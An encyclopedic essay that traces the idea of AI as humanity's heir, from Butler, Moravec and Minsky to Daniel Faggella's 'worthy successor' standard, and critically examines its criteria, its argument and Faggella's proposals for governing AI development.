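# The "worthy successor" idea: essays, interviews and symposia on what kind of AI should inherit the future

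## The question of an heir to humanity, before 2023

A "worthy successor" is a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, gave the phrase this meaning in 2023 and has since promoted the idea in essays, interviews and two symposia. He was answering an older question about whether machines that surpass people at most things could remain tools, share the world with people, or inherit it. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler speculated that people were building their own successors. In the 1980s and 1990s, robotics and AI researchers took up Butler's idea, and some welcomed the prospect.

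### Terms

Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of intellectual work. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. A household robot is badly aligned if it sweeps rubbish under the carpet because its owner asked for a floor that looks clean. Solving alignment would not by itself settle who should inherit the future, because a perfectly aligned machine might only be an excellent servant.

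A machine could have a claim of its own only if it were a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether a thinking machine would be like a dog, which is wronged when someone kicks it, or like a car, where a kick wrongs at most the owner. People who expect machines to count often warn against speciesism, giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species (for instance, caring less about a pain because a pig feels it). Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015. Critics dispute whether a preference for humans is always speciesism.

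Transhumanism seeks to change human bodies and minds through technology while keeping some continuity with present people. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, by the philosopher and critic Torres (2025), discusses a recent example, an interview with the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel hoped that people would one day be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but he did not want to become a computer program that simulates him. A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or built by them, with capacities far outside the human range, such as a mind that does a year's thinking in half a minute. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, even if humans die out. A person can want a longer life in a better body without being a successionist. The word "successionist" is contested, and many people described that way reject it.

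### Hans Moravec's "mind children"

The best-known early case for machine heirs is *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled that he had expected computers costing about ten thousand dollars to reach humanlike performance within forty years.

Moravec's argument starts from the claim, set out in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), that humans have two kinds of heredity. DNA carries the biological kind. Example, language, books and, lately, machines carry the cultural kind, which evolves far faster and, by Moravec's estimate, already holds far more information. Culture has so far needed human bodies and brains to sustain it. Moravec argued that once robots can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will no longer need humans and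 can pass from one generation of machines to the next. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called this a "genetic takeover" and wrote that human DNA would be "out of a job".

The machines, then, primarily inherit knowledge and skill. Moravec added values in 1991, when he described intelligent machines as "sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values", and therefore as children of human minds. This is the weakest part of his case, because earlier in the same essay he predicted that robots would slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own" as they made more decisions alone. He gave no reason why those purposes should stay close to human ones. If they drifted, the machines would have human knowledge but would not care about much of what humans cared about.

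Moravec welcomed the change because he thought biology served the mind badly. Genes usually survive a person's death in relatives and offspring, but he complained that too much of what a mind has worked to acquire dies with the person. He called people "uncomfortable halfbreeds", part biology and part culture, with many biological traits out of step with what the mind has since invented. Leithauser (1989) quoted the phrase in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his *New Yorker* review of Moravec's book. Moravec imagined a civilisation eventually spreading outward from the sun and turning lifeless matter into mind.

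Moravec wanted individuals to be able to take part in this, so he proposed transferring their minds to computers. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and scans the top few millimetres of brain. It writes a program that models the scanned layer, and the patient compares the program's signals with those of the living tissue. When the two match, the program takes over and the surgeon removes the layer. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer, which then gets a new body. The patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought, and Moravec took this continuity to show that the same person had survived.

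Others doubt that a person would survive uploading. Torres points out that anyone could copy an uploaded mind, so two of them might exist at once, one in France and one in China, and argues that a self cannot be in two places. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres quotes, calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. In 1989, Leithauser made the related complaint that Moravec took for granted that a machine can duplicate a mind, and so skipped the main controversy in his field. Moravec introduced "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for signals that make a robot continue or stop what it is doing, and Leithauser noticed that he soon dropped the marks. Dropping them does not show that such a robot feels anything, which is what decides whether it is a moral patient. If the doubters are right, Moravec's offer to individuals fails, but his account of culture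 outgrowing biology would still stand because it does not require anyone to survive uploading.

In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec said that robots taking over would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does. But the human species survives when children replace their parents, whereas a world of robots might contain no human beings. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Moravec's reassurance applies only to final extinction. He was much blunter in *Mind Children*, where he wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical essay on what its subtitle calls "the project to make human beings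 extinct", opens with that passage.

In his later essays Moravec left the Earth to people. The 1991 version has "meek humans" living on a nature preserve that machines subsidise from space. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) works out the arrangement in detail, with machines as tools on Earth and heirs in space. On Earth, robots run all the companies but cannot vote, and human voters tax the companies to pay everyone a pension from birth. Moravec was little worried about keeping even far superior minds in bondage, since engineers could build them to enjoy the role, with something like the whole of corporate law written into their motives. People who want to exceed broad human limits must give up their legal standing as humans, their income and their right to live on Earth. In return they get a severance payment and complete freedom in space.

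Out there they join companies that have lost their earthly parent firms. Moravec called both kinds "Exes", for ex-humans and ex-companies, and no human law binds them for long. They redesign themselves at will, trade inventions, merge and split, and an Ex that falls behind its neighbours is "likely to be eaten". Moravec expected a good deal of decency among them. He argued that beings that live for ages and remember billions of acquaintances have reason to guard their reputations, and that the trustworthy find partners more easily than cheats. But Darwinian selection remains "the final arbiter", even of the deep principles that serve as their moral code. On this account, whatever persists inherits the cosmos. Honesty may help an Ex persist, but Moravec gave no reason to expect that kindness or consciousness would.

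### Marvin Minsky's children

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, reached a similar conclusion starting from medicine. Minsky's (1994) *Scientific American* article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, began with the human lifespan. Average life expectancy had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum had stayed near 115. He attributed this limit to natural selection, which favours those who reproduce early and does little for anyone whose children have grown up. Curing one disease after another would not remove the limit, he argued, because cells make random chemical mistakes in too many different ways for the body to correct them all. He therefore proposed replacing worn parts of the body, and eventually the brain.

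Minsky conceded that nobody can swap one brain for another and remain the same person, since the knowledge in a brain makes up the person's identity. He proposed instead to replace the brain piece by piece, copying enough of what each part does to preserve its effects on the others. Nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom, would supply the parts. He wrote that "we'll be making ourselves into machines", so he thought it made little sense to talk of "us" and "them". He borrowed Moravec's term "mind-children" for the result.

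Minsky wanted more than a longer life. He believed that human wisdom had reached a plateau, and he supported this with a calculation based on experiments reviewed by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. People in these experiments read text, looked at pictures, or listened to music and nonsense syllables, and later took memory tests. In every experiment, they learned and retained no more than about two bits per second for any extended period. At that rate, studying twelve hours a day for a hundred years would yield about three billion bits, less than a compact disc of the time could hold. Minsky admitted that the experiments did not much resemble ordinary life. He believed that an artificial brain would have no such limit and might think a million times faster.

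For Minsky, the heirs receive human minds and room to enlarge them. He closed by writing that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He argued that people owe their minds to every creature that took part in evolution, and so have a duty to see that this work does not end in "meaningless waste". When he tried the ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. Most of his scientist friends disagreed with them and said they could use several centuries.

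This case depends on the machine being conscious, and Minsky dismissed doubts about that. He held that every philosophical proof that machines cannot feel or understand assumes what it sets out to prove, namely a "magical spark" with no detectable properties. In his view, thinking means having many ways to represent a problem and switching to another when one fails, and anyone who watched a machine do this would certainly take it for conscious. Observers may well do so, but they could be wrong, and an heir that only seemed conscious would be hard to describe as anyone's child.

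### Artificial children instead of natural ones

Moravec and Minsky both hoped that living people would take on the new form themselves, and the hope has lasted. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically. But a successor need not include anyone alive now. Torres, who calls the wish to leave biology behind "digital eugenics" and treats it as a variant of transhumanism, distinguishes uploading from creating AI systems that are separate from us from the start.

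In 2017, in a passage that Torres quotes, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued for heirs that are separate creatures from humans. Shiller reasoned that resources are finite, and that those now supporting human lives could do more good if spent on artificial beings. Once that is so, he argued, beneficence requires people to choose that their children "be artificial, rather than natural", and eventually to engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to creatures with better lives. These heirs need not inherit human memories or culture, since Shiller's only reason for favoring them is that their lives would go better. His conclusion assumes that artificial beings are moral patients. It also assumes that a better life elsewhere makes up for the loss of a good one here, which many people reject.

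### Which machines?

Shiller at least supplied a standard, the quality of the successors' own lives, but it is a narrow one that a population of contented machines could meet without learning or making anything. Torres attributes to Larry Page a position with hardly any standard, that digital life is the next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome is "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds go free.

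Minsky judged that no popular system of ethics, religious or humanist, had proved adequate for the choices ahead. He asked what the mind-children should know, how many of them people should produce, and "who should decide their attributes?" He did not answer these questions, except to advise wariness of any larger entities, such as cultures and sciences, that "get locked into forms that resist all further growth".

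In the abstract of his 1991 essay, and again in 1994, Moravec wrote that once robots could reason like people, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. He did not say what made the successor worthy, but the robots he had in mind could see, move, learn and reason, so competence seems to have been enough. The shared wording does not show that Faggella got the phrase from Moravec.

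Faggella came to the subject from business, as the founder of Emerj, a market research firm that studies artificial intelligence. He also hosts The Trajectory, a podcast on which he interviews researchers and philosophers about AGI and what might come after humanity. He agrees with Moravec and Minsky that intelligence should go beyond the human form, but unlike them he wants to settle beforehand what would make an heir fit. He thinks most of the machines that could replace people would be bad replacements, and he wants the builders to be able to say what a good one would be like.

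## The 2023 essay: what would make a successor worthy

Faggella set out his standard in the 2023 essay *A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI*. He argued that the proper reason to build AGI is to produce a good heir, and that other uses, such as curing diseases or running companies, are secondary. By the following spring the term had spread beyond his own site. *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, a podcast interview published on 3 May 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, includes about fifteen minutes on what a worthy successor is. Faggella still treats the essay as his main statement. He refers listeners to it in the notes to his *Joscha Bach* interview, the sixth in his Worthy Successor series, and in those to episode 34, from September 2026.

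### Two wordings of the definition

Faggella defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly hand it the future. In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes him describing a being that would surpass all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value".

A machine could fit one of these wordings but not another. It might persuade people to gladly hand over the future even though it was worth less than they were, or it might surpass humanity in every respect on Faggella's list while hardly anyone was glad about it. It is also unclear whose gladness counts, since people who disagree about what is valuable will be glad of different machines.

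Faggella seems to use "subsequently" to mean that moral value follows from the other three, so that a being with enough capability, intelligence and power to survive would matter more than we do. Philosophers disagree about whether moral standing can rise that way. On a common view, every human being already has full moral standing, and nothing could have more. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some entities might nevertheless stand above us, so that their lives would take priority over ours as ours do over a frog's. The most straightforward way he sees for an entity to do so is to have much more of something that people already think relevant to moral standing. For a classical utilitarian that would be the capacity for pleasure and pain, so a machine that could feel a thousand times as much joy as a person might count for more.

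Even on that view, the extra standing comes from the extra capacity for feeling. A machine that was a thousand times better at chemistry but felt nothing would gain no standing. Faggella needs a further condition to get from capability to value, so he requires two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. He was still explaining them in January 2026, in *AI After Us* (2026), a conversation with the journalist Robert Wright.

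### Consciousness

Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious, meaning that it has experiences. A person in a cold room feels the cold, while a thermostat that detects it and switches on the heating presumably feels nothing. He requires this because he thinks value has to be experienced by someone. If unconscious machines replaced humanity, they might cover the galaxy with remarkable engineering, but nothing would be good for any of them, and value would end with the last conscious animal.

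*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness, and cites Shelly Kagan's 2019 discussion of AI systems that are unconscious but act as agents. On such an account, someone who wrecked a machine's plans might wrong the machine. The machine would then have a claim on us, but this would do little to support Faggella's case. He wants an heir because of the goods it could reach, and it is hard to see how a being that feels nothing could have delight or love, or whatever lies beyond them.

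Faggella's argument therefore depends more heavily on machine consciousness than Moravec's did. Moravec's heirs were to carry human knowledge, which a machine can hold without feeling anything. Faggella's heirs would not be worthy at all unless they were conscious, and whether anyone could tell is a separate problem.

### Autopoiesis

The word "autopoiesis" means "self-making". The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the standard account of it in works from 1972 and 1980, as Schwitzgebel notes in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*. A living cell is the usual example. Its chemistry builds the membrane around it, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that do the building, so the cell continually produces itself.

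Faggella uses "autopoiesis" more ambitiously than biologists do, to mean a mind's capacity to keep developing new powers, experiences and kinds of value. "Open-endedness" would be a plainer term. A bacterium is autopoietic in the biologists' sense, but its descendants can divide for millions of years without developing any of these. Faggella cares more about a system that keeps inventing new kinds of experience, which an AI might do even if it relied on engineers for electricity and repairs and so might not count as self-producing to a biologist.

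Faggella requires a successor to keep growing because he thinks most value is still undiscovered. If he is right, a mind that stopped developing would never get beyond the small share of value it had found so far, as if evolution had stopped before there were any mammals. Minsky had a similar worry about cultures and sciences that stop growing, but he offered it as advice about what to avoid, not as a condition for being a fit heir.

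The biological sense of "autopoiesis" may still bear on his project. According to Schwitzgebel, doubters of AI consciousness, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, sometimes argue that consciousness requires autopoiesis and that AI systems lack it. If they are right, a machine would have to maintain and construct itself roughly as a cell does before it could have any experiences, and continued learning would not be enough. Schwitzgebel does not see why consciousness should depend on self-production. He adds that engineers could build self-producing AI systems anyway, and describes a minimal one. So even if consciousness does require autopoiesis, that would be a design requirement for a worthy successor and would not show that nobody could build one.

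### Further signs of worth

Faggella also wants a successor to have the capability, intelligence and staying power in his comparative definition. On the podcast that Sutner reports, Faggella described a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies, perhaps escape into other dimensions, and visit parts of space that people do not understand. A mind spread over many star systems would be much harder to destroy than one species on one planet, which a single asteroid or pandemic might wipe out.

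These abilities matter only because of what they protect. A swarm of unconscious probes could also populate a galaxy. Survival alone is a poor guide to worth, as Faggella's favourite comparison shows.

### Four imagined machines

Suppose an AI proves theorems no person can follow, ends every disease and settles the nearest thousand stars, but has no experiences. Under his standard, Faggella has to reject it as an heir because it lacks consciousness. He could still value it highly as a tool, since curing disease does people a great deal of good, and it would be a disaster only if it were all that was left.

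A conscious AI that stayed forever in one state of perfect bliss would learn nothing and never feel anything else. It would fail the essay's test because it lacks autopoiesis. Many people would dispute that verdict. If pleasure is the only good, and the machine has far more of it than humanity ever could, it is not obvious what the machine is missing.

Even some philosophers who put happiness at the centre of ethics want something more responsive than a blissful machine. David Pearce, whom Faggella interviewed in September 2026, hopes to replace suffering throughout the living world with gradients of bliss that remain sensitive to information. A creature with such feelings would always feel good, but how good would vary with its circumstances, so it could still respond to the world. Faggella asks for more than responsiveness. He thinks there are *kinds* of value still to be found, and anyone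 who rejects that claim has little reason to share his low opinion of the blissful machine.

The hardest case for the standard is a conscious and open-ended AI that is cruel to humans. It might compose works of great beauty, discover emotions we have no names for, and keep several million people in misery because it enjoys watching them. It would still have both required traits, since neither consciousness nor endless growth rules out cruelty. Anyone who replies that such a machine is not "morally valuable", or that nobody would gladly give it the future, is adding a third requirement of kindness, or at least the absence of cruelty. Faggella would then have to say how much of it he requires, because the two traits do not settle whether one act of cruelty would disqualify an otherwise magnificent machine.

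He plainly hopes a successor will treat people gently. In the interview with Sutner's publication, he said the bigger question is how humanity fades out, and asked, "Is it friendly? Is it bad?" But he does not make gentleness toward people a third necessary trait.

Finally, suppose an AI is conscious and open-ended and also treats humans well. It has both of the traits Faggella lists, but it could still fall short in degree, because he wants a successor more capable than all of humanity. It qualifies if it also meets that standard, which a kind machine with the mind of a clever twelve-year-old would not. Most people would choose the qualifying machine over the cruel one without hesitation, but they would be choosing it for how it treats humans, which is not part of either trait.

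### The argument, step by step

A standard for heirs does not yet tell anyone to want one. Faggella's reasons for wanting one come down to five steps:

1. Humans have access to higher goods than horseshoe crabs do. *(A moral judgement, resting on facts about human and crab minds.)*
2. Minds much greater than ours will reach goods beyond ours. *(A factual prediction about such minds, together with a moral judgement that what they reach will be good.)*
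3. So most value is still undiscovered. *(A factual claim about what is possible, resting on the same moral judgement.)*
4. Humanity in its present form will not last. *(Factual.)*
5. So the best aim is to create a mind that carries value on and extends it. *(Moral.)*

Horseshoe crabs feed, mate and move away from danger, but as far as anyone knows they have no friendships, jokes or mathematics. Most people will grant that human life holds goods that theirs does not, and probably also that it would have been a pity if evolution had never got beyond them. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both prefer it. Nobody has experienced life as a horseshoe crab, so nobody can apply Mill's test here, but the judgement does not seem reckless.

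The crab is also an example of why survival has little value on its own. If durability made a creature worthy, horseshoe crabs would be worthier than humans, because they have existed for more than 400 million years, over a thousand times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

The prediction about greater minds is less secure. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Nick Bostrom defends a modest version of it, that "some possible posthuman modes of being would be very good". He means beings whose capacity for health, thought or emotion far exceeds the human range. A person with a much richer emotional life and a memory that never failed might well live better than any of us. But Bostrom claims only that some such ways of life are possible, while Faggella's argument requires that greater minds are likely to find them. His main evidence for this is a comparison between two animals.

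In the human lineage, intelligence developed alongside feeling, parental care and life in groups. Many of the goods that we think make our lives better than a horseshoe crab's, such as friendship, depend on those as much as on intelligence. A machine might have the intelligence without the rest. Faggella's two traits help with this problem because they restrict the prediction to greater minds that can feel and keep developing, but they don't solve it, because a mind can also develop new ways to suffer. Humans can enjoy music and fall in love, but they can also be humiliated, tortured or kept awake by dread, and horseshoe crabs are presumably spared most of that. Someone who compared the two animals by the worst their lives can contain would make a gloomier prediction about greater minds.

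It is even harder to judge how much value remains undiscovered. A horseshoe crab cannot conceive of a symphony, and Faggella thinks there are higher goods that we likewise cannot conceive of. He may be right, but then no one can give an example. The comparison supports the claim that *some* value is beyond our reach. To say that we are missing *most* of it, we would need some idea of how far the scale extends above us, which we cannot infer from the single step between crabs and humans.

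The claim that humanity will eventually disappear is easier to accept, at least over a long enough period. Species change or die out, and in roughly a billion years the sun will make the Earth too hot for people. But that doesn't require anyone to build a successor this century. Faggella expects the end to come much sooner, and told Sutner's publication that if people build AGI, humanity will probably be "attenuated" not long afterwards and "fade out".

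That prediction can only partly support his conclusion. If humanity will fade because somebody builds AGI, that is no reason to build it. The argument works much better as advice to people who think AGI is inevitable. If a mind is going to displace us anyway, it is surely better for it to be conscious and still growing than efficient but without consciousness. Someone can accept this and still think nobody should build AGI.

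The argument depends most on its last step. Even if greater minds would reach greater goods and people will not be here forever, it does not follow that people ought to aim at creating those minds. Faggella also needs a moral premise, roughly that value counts equally whoever has it, and that its total range matters more than whether anyone like us is around to enjoy it. Critics who say that value is always value *to* someone reject this premise, so they can accept everything he says about horseshoe crabs and still reject his conclusion.

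Other people who share much of Faggella's outlook have drawn different conclusions from it. Bostrom later argued that it could be very good for *human beings* to become posthuman, which would let existing people reach the new goods themselves. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses possible minds enriched with "superhuman awareness and understanding and all manner of higher goods", much like what Faggella has in mind, but it is about sharing the world with them. Human goods, after all, arose without horseshoe crabs having to die out.

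Faggella's argument improves on Shiller's case for artificial children in one respect. Faggella could reject a planet of contented machines that never had a new thought, because he wants the range of value to grow as well as the amount. This requires him to defend a ranking of goods, including goods that no one has yet experienced.

### The flame and the torch

Faggella often illustrates this view by comparing life, with everything valuable in it, to a flame, and each species, including humanity, to a torch that carries the flame for a while. In his view, what matters is to keep the flame burning and make it brighter, and a person who insists that humans must rule for ever confuses the torch with the flame. He also uses the image in the title of another of his interview series, "Stewarding the Flame".

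A flame passed from torch to torch is a good image for the thought that value need not end with us, but it leaves two things out. One torch can light another and keep burning, so the image gives no reason why people should go. A flame also stays much the same as it passes between torches, whereas Faggella expects the successor to have kinds of value that humans cannot imagine. If the successor shared none of our loves or concerns, it is hard to see how it would be carrying on our flame. Moravec could have answered that the machines would inherit human culture. Faggella has to answer more abstractly that the successor continues the process by which living things have been acquiring new powers and new goods since long before there were humans.

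He calls this view "axiological cosmism". Axiology is the branch of philosophy that studies value, and "cosmism" refers to the scale on which he wants value to grow. On this view, the highest aim is to extend the range of value in the universe, most of which is still undiscovered. Human happiness matters as a very small part of that range.

Faggella takes the idea that everything strives to persist and to increase its power to act from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. He uses Spinoza's Latin word for power, *potentia*, to mean all the abilities that help living things persist. An animal's *potentia* includes its eyes, fear, memory and ability to cooperate. This helps explain why he describes moral value as coming "subsequently". If love and curiosity arose because they helped living things persist, then the way to get more goods like them is to add to the powers of living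 things.

But Spinoza's *Ethics* fits Faggella's argument poorly. In it, each thing strives to persist in *its own* being, and Spinoza remarks that a horse would be destroyed as much by turning into a man as by turning into an insect. He meant that a horse that gains power becomes a more powerful horse, not a different kind of thing. A Spinozist might therefore say that humans have good reason to become stronger and wiser as humans, but no reason to welcome a machine that replaces them. Faggella can keep the idea of growing power, but he has to apply it to life as a whole, whereas Spinoza applied it to each individual thing.

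Faggella's view is closer to Friedrich Nietzsche's. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet Zarathustra teaches that man is something to be overcome, a rope stretched between the animal and the overman. He says that man will be a laughing-stock to the overman, as the ape is to man. Faggella makes a similar comparison, using a horseshoe crab instead of an ape. Zarathustra also describes the "last man", a comfortable creature who claims to have invented happiness and wants nothing more. The AI that stays forever in one blissful state resembles the last man, and Faggella's demand for endless growth reflects much the same distaste for it that Zarathustra has for the last man.

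Nietzsche was thinking of people surpassing themselves through their own discipline and creativity. He did not suggest that they build the overman and hand the future over to it. Faggella mainly borrows an attitude from him, that people can be proud to be a stage on the way to something else. Readers who already feel that way may find this noble, but Nietzsche's poetry adds no argument for those who don't.

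### What becomes of people

Faggella thinks that living humans will probably fade out fairly soon after AGI arrives, and that they will not have much control over how it happens. He told Sutner's publication that they might be able to make sure "we've got a nice way of bowing out". He did not say that people should be killed or driven out to make room, and "gladly", in his definition, suggests a handover that people would welcome. Still, "bowing out" could also describe people leaving without having been asked whether they wanted to.

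He expects machines to change human life well before then. In the same interview he said that most people will have some kind of AI agent available at all times, and that constantly dealing with machines will make human experience very different. The Trajectory also presents merging people with machines, alongside AGI, as a way for life to expand beyond humanity. Some living people might then become part of what comes next, much as Moravec and Minsky hoped, though the essay's standard does not require a successor to include any of them.

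People might also retire into pleasure. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella and the technology writer John Koetsier discussed post-human bliss in advanced simulations. This might be a very pleasant end for the people inside. By Faggella's own standard, however, people who merely stayed happy there would not be carrying the flame any further, and the minds outside would have to find new value.

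Faggella predicts that humans will fade, and he could be wrong. He also claims that they should be glad to fade if their heir is good enough. This is a moral claim, and it would need defending even if the prediction came true, because expecting a loss doesn't oblige anyone to welcome it. Faggella's reply would be that the heir is worth more than the humans it replaces, which relies on the claim that value counts the same whoever has it. Companies are already trying to build AGI, which raises the question of what anyone should do with a standard like this in the meantime.

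## What Faggella wants done about AI development

Faggella wants people to build a successor eventually, but he does not want companies to race to build one now. In early 2024, soon after a conference on beneficial AGI in Panama City, he told Koetsier that minds that went beyond humanity would be "the great moral good", but that going "pedal to the metal" would not automatically produce a worthy successor. He did not think developers could take "the first thing that smells like strong AI", run it on a vast number of processors and expect it to spread value through the galaxy.

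He named no particular model, but the remark counts against the idea that a company could get a worthy successor just by enlarging its existing systems. He suggested that brain research might help, since connecting machines directly to human neurons could be part of how people reach AGI and might also help ensure that the result was conscious.

The Future of Life Institute's interviewer spent about sixteen minutes with Faggella on whether humanity should "eventually" create AGI. Someone can think it should and still want every laboratory to slow down this year. Faggella tends to play down the question of speed. *Introducing ‘The Trajectory’*, the Emerj statement that launched his podcast, calls the disagreement over speeding up or slowing down minor compared with the question "To what end are we developing AI?" But if a race would produce the wrong kind of mind, as he fears, the pace of development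 partly determines which end people reach.

### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

Faggella thinks people argue about AI as if everyone were either an accelerationist, who wants it developed as fast as possible, or a "doomer", who expects it to destroy humanity. He devised a grid of nine positions to replace these two camps and presented it at the Panama conference. London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella* (2024) describes the grid's two axes as the future people want and the methods they would use to get there.

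The columns represent views on how far beyond humanity intelligence should go. People in the preservation column want firm rules against anything that begins to exceed humans, including brain implants. Those in the progression column would accept implants and strong AI, mostly as tools, in a civilisation that stays human at its core. Those in the ascension column hope future minds will surpass us as far as we have surpassed our distant ancestors.

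The rows show how tightly AI development should be controlled. "Controlled" means strict national and international law. "Collaborative" is closer to the present arrangement of treaties and bodies such as the United Nations, and "open" means no regulation.

| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Controlled** | Strict law forbids minds beyond the human (Roman Yampolskiy, near the border with A2) | Strict law keeps strong AI a tool | Strict law governs the making of posthuman minds |
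| **B. Collaborative** | Treaties discourage minds beyond the human | Treaties guide AI and human enhancement (Yoshua Bengio; Faggella for the present) | Treaties guide the making of posthuman minds (Faggella in the long run) |
| **C. Open** | Nobody regulates, and people choose to stop at the human level | Anyone may build tools and enhancements | Anyone may build posthuman minds |

Faggella observed that people who favour preservation also tend to favour control, because it would take a powerful authority to stop everyone from building implants or AI. Cell C1 is therefore an odd position, since a single determined company could defeat its aim by building them. He also said that strict control need not mean authoritarian government, though it carries that risk.

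Faggella told Koetsier that he gravitated to B3 but that it might make sense to stay in B2 "for a little while", and that none of these labels was permanent. This puts him, for now, in the same cell as the prominent computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By Faggella's account, Bengio thinks nobody can assume that the first thing an arms race produces will be a great flowering of value. Bengio wants to keep a human core of values and is open to a much more gradual ascension. He and Faggella could probably sign the same treaty, although they hope for different things in the centuries after it.

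Bengio had not always been worried. When Faggella polled AI researchers eight or nine years earlier, Bengio dismissed the risk, even over the next hundred years. He later told Faggella that the systems he worked on had seemed, from close up, far too stupid to become dangerous, and that he had resisted the thought that his life's work might help to end humanity.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, wants controls strict enough to keep AI from becoming more than a tool. According to Faggella, Yampolskiy holds that posthuman value does not count, however rich a posthuman's experiences might be. Faggella said he disagreed. They disagree partly about danger, but a proof that AGI was safe would not settle the dispute, because Yampolskiy would still see nothing to gain from a successor.

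The grid usefully separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about methods. It doesn't account for time, so Faggella needs two cells to describe himself. It also doesn't account for how good the successor is, so Larry Page, who reportedly expected a good outcome if people simply let digital minds go free, belongs in the same column as Faggella, who would reject most of those minds as successors.

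### A world body for steering AI

In *The International Governance of AI*, an essay written after Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, Faggella proposed a global body with two jobs. In the first, "Steering", the body would keep an up-to-date map of the good and bad futures humanity might move towards, with the support of the public and national leaders. In the second, "Transparency", it would set rules for the lawful development and use of AI and brain-enhancing technologies, and a task force would detect and deter stockpiling, aggression and reckless development. Faggella expected this to be far more complicated than nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

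He wanted the planning to run backwards from the distant future:

1. Agree on ultimate goals and values.
2. Work out which outcomes would be good or bad over the next 100 to 200 years.
3. Do the same for the next 20 to 60 years.
4. Choose present policies and international norms that lead towards the good outcomes.
5. Decide what individuals, nations and organisations must each do to bring about the nearer outcomes.

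He also recommended measures to build trust between countries, such as youth exchanges and real-time translation between English and Mandarin.

Faggella based his plan on the assumptions that people always act in their own interest and that powerful new technologies lead to arms races by default. The prize in an AI arms race would be control of the computers that house AI and, increasingly, human experience, and he thought the winner might be the last human empire. But a war over AGI could kill everyone, so even entirely selfish governments have a reason to limit the race. He also believed that people could perhaps slow the development of intelligence beyond humanity but could not stop it, so he proposed guiding it rather than banning it permanently.

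Faggella acknowledged that the plan might fail. Bureaucracies might move too slowly, and AI might be impossible to monitor because it is "just code". A united government might be impossible to achieve without a war that nobody would survive. He wrote that agreement on preferable futures was "probably impossible", although such agreement is the first of his five steps. The transparency half of the plan could still work without it, because countries that disagree completely about the year 2200 can still allow inspectors into one another's data centres, much as rival powers have inspected one another's missiles.

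His assumption that people only ever serve their own interests causes him more trouble, because it is hard to see why such people would gladly give the future to a being that is not human. Selfish governments might well agree to keep AI under control, but they would have little reason to agree to be surpassed. A body that needed public support would therefore be more likely to stay in the progression column for good than to move on to ascension. Faggella did not explain what should happen then, though he believed that nobody could stop the process for ever.

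The timetable is another difficulty. In the essay, Faggella expected very powerful AI around 2040 to 2060, but when Koetsier looked ahead to the next five to thirty years, Faggella replied that "we may only have two or three". A process that begins with agreement on humanity's ultimate values would take longer than three years. He thought that ChatGPT had shaken people only a little, and that most of them would not look honestly at what was coming until there was a bigger shock. He uses "Political Singularity" for the moment when the public does so and sees that whether to create a godlike AI, and on what conditions, is the most important political question.

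### The interviews on governance

Faggella ran a series of interviews on AGI governance, separate from his series on successors. Its first guest was Sébastien Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, according to The Trajectory's *Sébastien Krier*, and it reached its eighth episode in September 2025. The notes to The Trajectory's *Stephen Ibaraki* (2024) describe the subject of the series as the "means, objectives, and implementation" of structures for governing AGI. Ibaraki founded AI for Good, an initiative of the UN's telecommunications agency. The notes to both episodes refer listeners to Faggella's governance essay.

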